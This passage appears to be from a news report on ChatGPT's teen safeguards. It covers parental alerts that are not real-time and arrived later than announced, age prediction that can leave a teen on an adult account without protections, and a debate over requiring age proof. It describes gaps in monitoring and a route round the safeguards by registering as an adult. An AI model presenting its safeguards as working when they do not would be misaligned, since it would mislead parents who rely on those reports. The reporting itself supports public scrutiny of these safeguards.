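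According to OpenAI's help page, alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. OpenAI was less cautious in its launch announcement, where it promised alerts about eating disorders that did not begin until 10 September, more than three weeks later. The test of age prediction showed that parents can also be misled by the chats themselves. A mother who reads a chat in which ChatGPT addresses her son as a 13-year-old would naturally assume that the teenage protections are on, but he may be using an adult account without them.

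OpenAI could easily fix some of this. It could show parents whether alerts are active yet and add the time of the conversation to each alert. It could also publish how many accounts are linked and how many serious conversations it missed that its reviewers later found. In late October the company said it would improve age prediction and restrict practical information about weapons for under-18s, even in reply to questions that seem harmless. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on how it detects and blocks dangerous content, in early 2027, according to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*.

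The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work, and to treat all users as minors until they prove they are adults. If OpenAI turned away only the teenagers who admitted their age, many could register as adults and lose the refusals and parental alerts they have now. But checking everyone would mean asking hundreds of millions of adults for a selfie or an identity document.
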